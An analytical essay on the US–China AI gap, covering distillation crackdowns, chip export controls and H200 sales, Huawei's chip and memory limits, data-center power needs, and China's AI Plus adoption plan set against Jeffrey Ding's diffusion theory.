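Developers have trouble telling distillation apart from ordinary use. NPR (2026) reported that in April Chan compared the task to looking for "needles in an enormous haystack", though he thought American companies could help one another by sharing information. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. The company also separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones.

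In November, Washington then also restricted remote access to advanced American chips, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. The restriction affects Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad. Later that month, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributed delays in Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to both the chip rules and the blocks on distillation. Because the two measures came so close together, it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown.

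Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months but expects the wait to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out, on either schedule. With a release every six months, the company's lag grows from 5 to 11 months before the next one and averages 8. With a release every 12 months, it grows from 5 to 17 and averages 11. The national lag would grow by less if other Chinese companies released strong models in between.

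### Shared base models and resold data

*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter AI Proem, gives a different explanation based on conversations in Beijing. The evidence is anecdotal, and the people quoted are anonymous.

In this account, DeepSeek publishes a base model near the frontier, and other Chinese companies build on it instead of paying for their own. They then buy training data that American developers have already used. A developer such as Google might pay a supplier about $10 million for one or two months of exclusive use of a set of expert-labeled examples. Afterward, Chinese companies could buy part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million. Some of the newsletter's sources said that combining such data with distillation could achieve 80 to 90 percent of the capability for a tenth to a fifth of the money.

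If this is right, the lag depends mainly on how long the exclusive period lasts and how long the follower then takes to train its model. Longer exclusivity contracts would lengthen the lag, while more American compute would have little effect on it.

The newsletter's author doubts that the story is complete. One source claimed that Kimi K2.5 was built on DeepSeek V3, but according to Nvidia's description, Moonshot made K2.5 by training its own K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens. Kimi K3 fits the story even less well. It has far more parameters than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Moonshot is unlikely to have simply reused DeepSeek's weights. Moonshot could still have borrowed design ideas, which DeepSeek publishes for anyone to use.

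### Whether efficiency can make up for compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that developers with a tenth of the frontier's compute probably cannot fully make up for the shortfall. It expected distillation to narrow the gap several-fold and the other methods to help both sides. It also noted that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed reasoning models, the scaling laws that guide training, and modern language models based on the Transformer design. Epoch AI called its evidence limited and did not rule out a breakthrough that would change its conclusion.

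The opposing view is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. A company with little compute has a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. It can also take more risks, because a failed experiment costs it much less than a failed run costs OpenAI. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts attribute the narrowing gap to such efficiency and to distillation. According to Fortune (2026), many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model as good as Moonshot's Kimi K3 until at least six months after its July release.

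K3's preliminary ECI score lay on the existing Chinese trend, so the model is weaker evidence for this view than the surprise it caused suggests. Scarce compute may explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones. But to overtake them with a tenth of the compute, Chinese developers would need methods more than ten times as efficient. They would also have to keep rivals from copying those methods, which is difficult for companies that publish their models and much of their research. Some methods save more compute at larger scale, so American developers could gain more from a Chinese discovery than its inventors did.

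Epoch AI thought the gap in capabilities was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American data centers were growing rapidly and export controls were limiting China's access to chips. It was less certain about the longer run.

### What the compute gap still decides

Compute determines how many experiments a developer can run at once. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage would make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, so by the same rule a tenfold advantage would make research about three times as fast. The benefit is less than proportional because some experiments depend on the results of others. It may grow as AI systems do more of the research, since compute would then also determine how many AI researchers a developer can run.

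Compute also limits how many customers a developer can serve. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned together. Lower prices and weaker demand may explain part of the difference. But a developer that lacks the compute to serve more customers loses revenue it could spend on chips, which can prolong the shortage.

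Heim's larger claim is that the United States, with roughly ten times the compute, can employ ten times as many AI workers. This holds only if a worker needs the same amount of compute in both countries. A fuller calculation is

ratio of AI workers = compute ratio × (American share used for AI workers ÷ Chinese share) × (Chinese compute per completed task ÷ American compute per completed task).

Suppose both countries devote the same share of their compute to AI workers, and a Chinese model uses a third as much compute per attempt. The American advantage falls from 10 times the compute to 3.3 times as many attempts. But if the American model succeeds in 80 percent of attempts and the Chinese one in 50 percent, and each keeps trying until it succeeds, they need 1.25 and 2 attempts on average, so the United States completes 5.3 times as many tasks. On harder tasks, with success rates of 60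 and 5 percent, it would complete 40 times as many.

The difference in compute per attempt is unknown. Prices are a poor guide because they include profit margins and vary widely. Kimi K3 was only slightly cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was far cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5. Counting chips alone can also mislead, because according to Epoch AI, worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

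Chinese efficiency reduces the American advantage only if Americans cannot use the same models. If an open-weight Chinese model does a job with a third of the compute, an American company can run it too, and the American advantage for that job is still tenfold. The advantage would shrink to 3.3-fold if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models or the United States banned them.

The share of compute used for research also matters. Parrack starts with nine units of American compute and one Chinese unit. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for AI workers and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each used as much for research as all of China, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

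Ten times as many workers may produce less than ten times as much. Customer inquiries are mostly separate tasks, so output can grow nearly in proportion to the number of workers as long as there are enough inquiries. Research is harder to divide, and Parrack's estimate implies much smaller gains there. For now, a lack of work does not seem to be the main limit. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

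## Nvidia's H200 and the gaps in power, chips, data centers, models and applications

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. The US had barred such exports until then. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the older H100, though it has more memory.

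The government takes its cut through a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia imports them into the United States, where they incur the tariff, before sending them to China. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes a precedent from earlier in 2025. The administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules, allowed them again three months later, and then announced a 15 percent fee on them. Washington began reviewing applications to export the H200 one by one in January 2026. Applicants must show that the exports will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

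### The arguments over the sale

Opponents wanted to keep Chinese developers short of compute. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It predicted that Chinese developers would use them to catch up in models and to build data centers abroad that would compete with American ones. This argument relies on the gap in national compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s, so three million H200s would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at that rate.

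Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for selling to China. He said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He was concerned about the gap between American and Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia will probably buy from Huawei, and its money and bug reports help Huawei improve.

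The Chinese government seems to have reasoned in much the same way, so it limited purchases. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

### How many chips arrived

Washington had approved ten H200 buyers by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in mid-July. That month Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prioritize Chinese chips for running their models. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

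By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, so the total on the mainland was probably in the tens of thousands. Intermediaries had also brought in small quantities. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing to approve their import. The combined rated speed of that stockpile is about two-thirds that of Huawei's output for the year.

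On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended October 25. That figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it comes to only $4,000 a chip, while Nvidia's newer B300 costs roughly $40,000. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the stockpile as sales to China in that quarter, or the estimate is too high.

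Both sides in the American debate assumed that China would buy whatever Washington allowed. Because Beijing held back on buying, China did not get the three million chips opponents feared, and Nvidia did not win back the market Huang wanted.

China may also have gained less computing power from buying H200s than from using American chips remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that Washington's November restriction on remote access to American chips could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. A year of H200 sales at the October rate would come to less than $10 billion.

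### The gap in each layer

Huang divides the AI industry into five layers, each dependent on the ones below it. From the bottom up, they are energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. In the table, the electricity figure comes from Asia Times, the model scores from Artificial Analysis, and the rest from Epoch AI. The directions for energy and infrastructure are inferences.

| Layer | Measure | Latest figure | Date | Direction |
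|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Generating capacity added | China: 540 gigawatts | 2025 | Probably widening in China's favor |
| Chips: performance | Peak 4-bit speed, Nvidia B300 against Huawei Ascend 950 | 6.75 to 1 | 2026 | Widening, to about 17.5 to 1 in 2027 |
| Chips: output | Computing power produced, Nvidia against Huawei | 26 to 1 | 2026 | Depends on Huawei's supply of memory |
| Infrastructure | Share of AI compute delivered since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10% | October 2026 | Probably widening |
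| Models | Best American against best Chinese model | 65 against 46 points | November 2026 | Widening, from 12 points in late October to 19 |
| Applications | AI revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic against six leading Chinese firms | About 10 to 1 | October 2026 | Unknown |

The electricity figure covers only China, so it does not give a ratio. Asia Times contrasts it with demand from American data centers, which forecasters expect to roughly double by 2030, to about 9 percent of US electricity. For applications, revenue is a poor guide to how widely factories, hospitals and offices use AI, since many Chinese models are free to download.

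China's share of compute is probably falling, because its chipmakers produce much less than a tenth of the world's new supply. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese AI compute production, which puts the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Nvidia alone should produce 23 million. To keep a tenth of new compute, China would need at least 2.4 million, so more than half would have to come from abroad.

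ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. Smuggling has also been a large source of compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the country's total compute.

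These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US bans from export to China, according to Technopolis News. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, says the training may have happened in data centers outside China.

### How much power an Ascend cluster needs

A surplus in one layer makes up for a shortage in another only if the first can do the second's job. A data center needs both chips and electricity, so

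usable compute = the smaller of (number of chips × speed per chip) and (power × speed per watt).

More power helps only if power is the limit, and the same is true of chips. But an operator with enough electricity can compensate for inefficient chips by running more of them.

Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the specifications needed for an example. Nvidia's B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws 1,000 watts. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 752 trillion and draws 700 watts. Matching 100,000 B200s therefore takes

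100,000 × 2,250 ÷ 752 ≈ 299,000 Ascend chips,

which draw 209 megawatts instead of 100. The Ascend cluster needs three times as many chips and 2.1 times as much power.

Servers and networks need power too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips. Its computing equipment uses about 170 megawatts to provide the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The 100,000 B200s equal about 227,000 H100s, so an Ascend cluster built like Horinger would need about 480 megawatts before cooling to match them. If a B200 cluster has similar overheads, it would need about 230 megawatts.

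The extra 250 megawatts are affordable. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would cost about $150 million a year. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, so a site large enough to match the B200s would cost about $18 billion. The extra electricity would add less than 1 percent of that each year and take up about 0.05 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025.

Huawei's newest chips may need even more power for the same rated speed. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger's next building, which will use the Ascend 950, imply about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That would raise the whole cluster's power requirement to about 830 megawatts, which is still small for a country that adds hundreds of gigawatts a year.

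### Why electricity cannot replace missing chips

At Horinger's rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, or 0.3 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025. Solar and wind farms usually produce far less than their full capacity, but even if the new plants averaged a fifth of full output, Huawei's chips would use less than 2 percent of the new electricity.

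Matching Nvidia's output would take about 48 gigawatts, which China could plausibly supply. It would also take about 39 million chips of the kinds Huawei is making in 2026, but Huawei will make about 1.5 million, and doubling China's electricity supply would not increase its chip output.

This limit also applies to Huawei's large systems. Its CloudMatrix connects 384 chips to work as one machine, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans systems of up to 8,192. Such systems can suit models made of many specialized parts, because the operator can spread the parts across many weak chips. But each chip used in one system is unavailable for another.

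The mainland has spare electricity but too few chips. American licenses allow each Chinese company up to 100,000 H200s, but most must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The chips are in Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says cannot power them.

China's electricity would matter much more if China solved its chip shortage while the United States ran short of power. A *LessWrong* commenter, in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 for this reason. The forecast depends on China mastering extreme ultraviolet lithography by then. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

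A chip shortage hinders serving many users more than it hinders training one strong model. Consistent with this, Beijing told companies to use scarce American H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Chinese chips for inference, where a large domestic market can support Huawei.

### Memory and the direction of the chip gap

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei's output more than its processors do. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the US restricted HBM exports in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The shortage has already affected Huawei's products. The version of the Ascend 950 that makes up half of its output this year probably uses slower memory. Huawei designed it for reading a user's prompt, which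 needs less bandwidth than writing the answer.

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia's advantage in output is then its advantage in memory supply multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
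| Total computing power produced | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

The gap in memory supply is wide but closing, because China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. The gap in computing power per gigabyte is much narrower but widening, because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. Whether Huawei appears to be catching up or falling behind therefore depends on which gap an analyst looks at.

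The choice of starting point can also reverse the trend in total output. Counting stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory, Nvidia's advantage in 2026 is 26-fold. It would nearly quadruple to about 100-fold in 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM. Counting only Chinese HBM in both years, the advantage halves. The 100-fold figure leaves out any smuggling, so it is a scenario, not a forecast of Huawei's total output.

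For running models, how fast a chip can read its memory often matters more than how fast it does arithmetic. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage on that measure falls from 71-fold in 2026 to 32-fold in 2028. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips may already offer equal memory speed per dollar, although Epoch AI had to assume a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend.

The comparison of single chips also depends on the measure. Blablová and Rahman found that the gap between the best Western and Chinese chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025. Epoch AI's later figures show a growing gap, nearly sevenfold in 2026. The earlier comparison used 16-bit arithmetic. The later one used 4-bit arithmetic, which is much faster but less precise, and which developers use mainly to run finished models. Huawei's Ascend 950 is also slower than the older 910C, at about 0.5 H100-equivalents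 compared with 0.76, because its processor is smaller. Huawei probably made it smaller because small chips are less likely to contain a defect.

### Whether export controls preserve the lead or shorten it

The case for the controls is that they limit both the speed of Huawei's chips and the number it can make. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many chips Huawei can make.

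Epoch AI expects these constraints to last through 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about a seventh of what Nvidia may make in 2028. Software is another constraint. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

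Critics of the controls argue that they have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia once held 90 percent or more of China's AI chip market, and by 2025 domestic chips had about 41 percent. An essay in Asia Times argues that slowing China at the frontier and strengthening its domestic suppliers are therefore "the same policy". Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

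These sales figures overstate China's self-sufficiency. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Of the 1.5 million Ascends expected in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, although another 750,000 use slower memory that could also be Chinese.

Huawei's customers may help it more in the long run than its current sales suggest. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find the faults in Huawei's software, and Chinese developers may be more willing than closed American developers to share details of their models. Huawei is also working on a way to stack processors vertically, which would partly make up for its lack of advanced lithography. Many of the tools it needs are not subject to export controls. But the first Ascend chip to use the method is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack more advanced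 processors.

The disagreement is about what China would have done without the controls. Its government had identified hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the main American restrictions. It also limited H200 imports in 2026, which shows that it still sought self-sufficiency after Washington allowed sales. This weakens Huang's argument, because Nvidia cannot keep Chinese customers dependent on its chips if Beijing restricts imports. However, the earlier controls may have convinced Beijing that American supplies were unreliable, so its response in 2026 does not show how it would have acted if Washington had never imposed them.

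Chinese companies had less reason than their government to switch away from Nvidia. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Companies that pay such prices would presumably have bought more from Nvidia and less from Huawei if both governments had let them. The controls therefore probably helped Huawei gain customers faster, even if the state would have supported Huawei anyway.

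A chip shortage reduces what Chinese developers can train and run this year, while better software and factories would help Huawei mostly after 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence within three to five years therefore has good reason to accept a stronger Huawei later in exchange for a larger American lead in compute now. Which country's chips and software the rest of the world will eventually use should matter more to someone who expects the contest to last decades.

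## China's AI Plus plan: the gap in economic use

In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through almost every part of the economy and society by 2035. Its numerical targets are for how widely people use AI, not how capable the best Chinese model is, so leaderboards and chip counts can't show whether the plan is working.

### What the two governments planned

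The State Council (2025) named six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government, and international cooperation. These include uses such as product design, farm machinery, AI tutors, and help with medical diagnosis. The council aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent economy" by 2035.

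To reach its goals, the plan offers national test sites for new applications, government purchasing, public and private finance, and easier access to publicly funded copyrighted material. Universities may give students credit for contributing to open-source projects, and officials are to tolerate failed trials.

In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan says plans of this kind work by "call and response": the leadership signals a priority, then local officials, companies and investors compete to act on it. Chongqing responded in December 2025 with its own plan, which set a target of more than 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national date. A national plan for manufacturing followed in January 2026. Its goals include 1,000 model enterprises, according to CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

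Nobody can say whether China is on course to reach 70 percent, because the State Council did not define what the percentage measures. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese legal and policy specialists, whether it covers the six fields or the whole economy, and got different answers. The smart devices include phones, cars and home appliances, so buying a new phone might count toward the target.

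The main official evidence of progress is a count of individual users. According to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, found that more than 700 million people, over half the population, were using generative AI by June 2026. The share was 42.8 percent in December 2025. If it keeps rising by about 7 points every six months, it will be just over 70 percent at the end of 2027.

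But the number of users grew fastest before the plan. ThePrint's *China's AI Push has scale. But substance?* reports that it rose by 266 million in the first half of 2025, to 515 million. It then rose by only 87 million in the second half and by about 100 million in the first half of 2026. The jump coincided with the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 and can't be attributed to AI Plus. Most of this use is also very different from reorganizing a factory, since 76 percent of users ask AI to answer questions. Use at work is growing, though. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026) reports that use of office applications more than doubled in a year.

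Sheehan doubted that the plan would speed up adoption much. Local governments had spent heavily on earlier technology campaigns, but their revenue had since fallen, and private investment in Chinese AI companies dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Fitting AI into a company's work is also harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app, which is what the "Internet Plus" campaign of 2015 often required. However, the richest cities still have money, and official approval makes it politically safer for local officials to experiment.

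The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) a month before AI Plus. The plan describes the main obstacle in similar terms, as "limited and slow adoption of AI, particularly within large, established organizations". Its chapter on adoption sets no numerical target. It proposes places where companies can test AI under relaxed rules, national standards for fields such as health care, energy and agriculture, and measurements of how much AI raises productivity there. Other chapters encourage small businesses to use open-weight models and employers to pay for AI training.

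The two governments therefore agree that using AI matters, but Beijing gives officials a goal and leaves them to find ways to meet it, while Washington mostly tries to remove obstacles for private companies. The US Action Plan also puts more weight on winning. It calls for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems, make the best use of them, and get other countries to adopt American technology.

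### Ding's argument that adoption decides who leads

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that widespread use, not invention, determines which country gains most from a new technology. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and make other technologies more valuable.

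In Ding's theory, a country has to train large numbers of ordinary engineers, who then adapt the technology to one industry after another. Productivity rises across the economy, often decades after the invention, and the country that spreads the technology fastest pulls ahead of its rivals. A few brilliant laboratories or one dominant industry are not enough to produce these economy-wide gains.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, reviews his historical cases. Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because mechanization spread through many of its industries, helped by institutes that taught mechanics in the evenings. In the late 19th century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, and by applying basic chemical processes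 in many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, yet computers spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding uses the Soviet Union to warn against judging a country's technological strength by counting its inventions. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, but its productivity growth was already slowing. One comparison of nine areas of technology ranked it best at pioneering and worst at adoption.

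Ding thinks that China has a similar problem today, with its ability to spread technology well behind its ability to invent it. In testimony to a congressional commission, Ding (2023), in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, sorted the indicators of the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups and averaged each country's world rankings:

| Average world ranking | China | United States |
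|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China came close to the United States in innovation but was 20 places behind in diffusion. The United States also did worse on diffusion than on innovation, so both countries have a "diffusion deficit", and China's is larger. Ding chose which indicators counted as innovation and which as diffusion, and an average of rankings is a poor measure of how large the differences are.

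As further evidence, Ding cites China's rank of 83rd in a 2017 index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2020 and 2021, only 29 Chinese universities employed anyone who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. Ding treats employing at least one such person as the minimum standard for training competent AI engineers. But the measure counts universities, not graduates, and a department can teach well without publishing at such conferences.

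Ding concludes that Washington worries too much about Chinese breakthroughs and about leaks of American ones. He would rather see it train more AI engineers, including at community colleges, help small businesses adopt AI, and keep admitting Chinese students.

### Replies to Ding

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory explains the past better than it guides the present, because people recognize a general-purpose technology with confidence only after it has transformed the economy, and few politicians plan decades ahead. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many kinds of patents mention a technology. The long delay before economic gains appear also makes the theory hard to test. If firms see no gain from AI this year, that would be consistent with Ding's theory, but also with AI being less useful than he thinks.

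David Kang objects that size matters. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Japan's population was too small for that. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. China's economy is about 65 percent as large as America's, while Japan's reached 71 percent at its peak and was far more productive per person. This supports Ding's measure of power, but it does not refute Kang's arithmetic, which implies that China can be slower at adoption and still end up with the larger economy.

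Sheehan disputes the premise. He thinks China did "a pretty amazing job" of spreading technology over the past 20 years, from factory equipment to internet services. Ding's evidence is also getting old. In 2023 he cited sources from 2019 and 2020 to show that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, among other technologies. China now installs more robots than all other countries combined. Ding already treats high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions to the pattern. He could add robots, but each new exception makes the pattern less convincing.

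Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and drive its own spread. Steam engines could not design the factories that used them, but an AI system that could study a company's software, rewrite it and train the staff would do some of the work that, in Ding's theory, requires engineers. A country with better models and more chips could then catch up quickly in adoption, and the gap in models would partly determine the gap in use. So far, adoption looks more like what Ding describes. In an early 2026 interview, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he still expected a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

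Politics could slow adoption as well. Drezner notes that Ding says little about the losers from new technology. Drivers in Wuhan have protested against Baidu's robotaxis. Singer argues in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the success of AI Plus could accelerate social unrest. The State Council seems aware of the danger, because in its plan it also tells officials to assess the risks to employment.

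### Which country uses AI more

The answer depends on what one counts. In the table, the Chinese figure for individuals comes from CNNIC, and the American one is a St. Louis Federal Reserve estimate quoted in the newsletter China Innovation Watch. The figures for firms come from the US Census Bureau, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Epoch AI estimated the revenue, and the robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

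| Measure | China | United States | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Over 50% of the population, June 2026 | 54.6% of working-age adults, 2025 | Use of generative AI; in China, at least once in six months |
| Firms | No comparable figure | 24.6% of all firms and 40.7% of those with 250 or more employees, autumn 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Spending | About a tenth of the American figure, October 2026 | Combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | What customers worldwide pay leading developers |
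| Industrial robots | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 | New robots installed in 2025, with or without AI |

China installed far more industrial robots than the United States, and more than twice as many per person. But an industrial robot may just repeat a programmed movement, so these figures mainly show how readily factories automate, not how much they use AI.

China also has many more individual users of generative AI, about twice the entire American population. It is unclear which country has the higher rate of use, because the Chinese percentage includes small children and the very old, while the American one leaves them out. If two-thirds of China's people are of working age and nine in ten users belong to that group, about 68 percent of working-age Chinese use generative AI, more than the American figure. But the American survey is older, and use in the United States had been rising by about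 10 points a year.

The Wire China reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones. It adds that use of models such as Qwen and DeepSeek is hard to measure, because people can download them and run them on their own machines. User counts also don't distinguish someone who asked a chatbot one question in March from someone who works with it all day.

The United States leads in spending, but price differences distort the comparison. If Chinese developers charged a fifth as much for the same amount of work, a tenth of the revenue would mean half the use. OpenAI and Anthropic also have many customers abroad, so some of their revenue doesn't come from American use.

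Surveys of firms are even harder to compare. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked American businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the figure jumped to about 18 percent, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). The new wording raised the figure more than the next eleven months of growth did. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The Census survey includes many small firms, which use AI less, but this can't fully explain the difference, because even the largest firms in that survey were at only 40.7 percent months later. A Chinese survey that reported 50 percent could therefore put China well ahead of the United States or well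 behind, depending on which survey it was compared with.

The Census data also cast doubt on the Action Plan's claim that health care is especially slow to adopt AI. In autumn 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used it, slightly more than the average for all businesses. Large firms, which the plan also singles out, use AI more than small ones. The White House may still be right that they use it superficially. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

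### Chips and cheap models

A chip shortage limits how much AI each person can use more than how many people use it. Answering an occasional question takes little computing, while an agent working through a long task may generate thousands of times as much text. Suppose 90 percent of one country's workers each use 10,000 tokens a day, and 50 percent of another's each use a million. The first country has the higher penetration rate, but the second uses about 56 times as many tokens when averaged over all workers. China could therefore meet its 2030 penetration target and still have AI do much less of its work than the US does.

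The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, counted by where the compute is located. That is nearly thirty times as much per person, although American data centers also serve foreign customers. Total compute also matters because it affects how many agents a country can run. Chinese companies are spending less on catching up, too, with capital spending about a tenth of their American competitors', according to *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

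Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes extra engineering work, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The engineers who do this work are not available to install AI in factories.

Despite the shortage, China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) in June 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to CNNIC. Wang's article does not specify the precision, but if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it would be about 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

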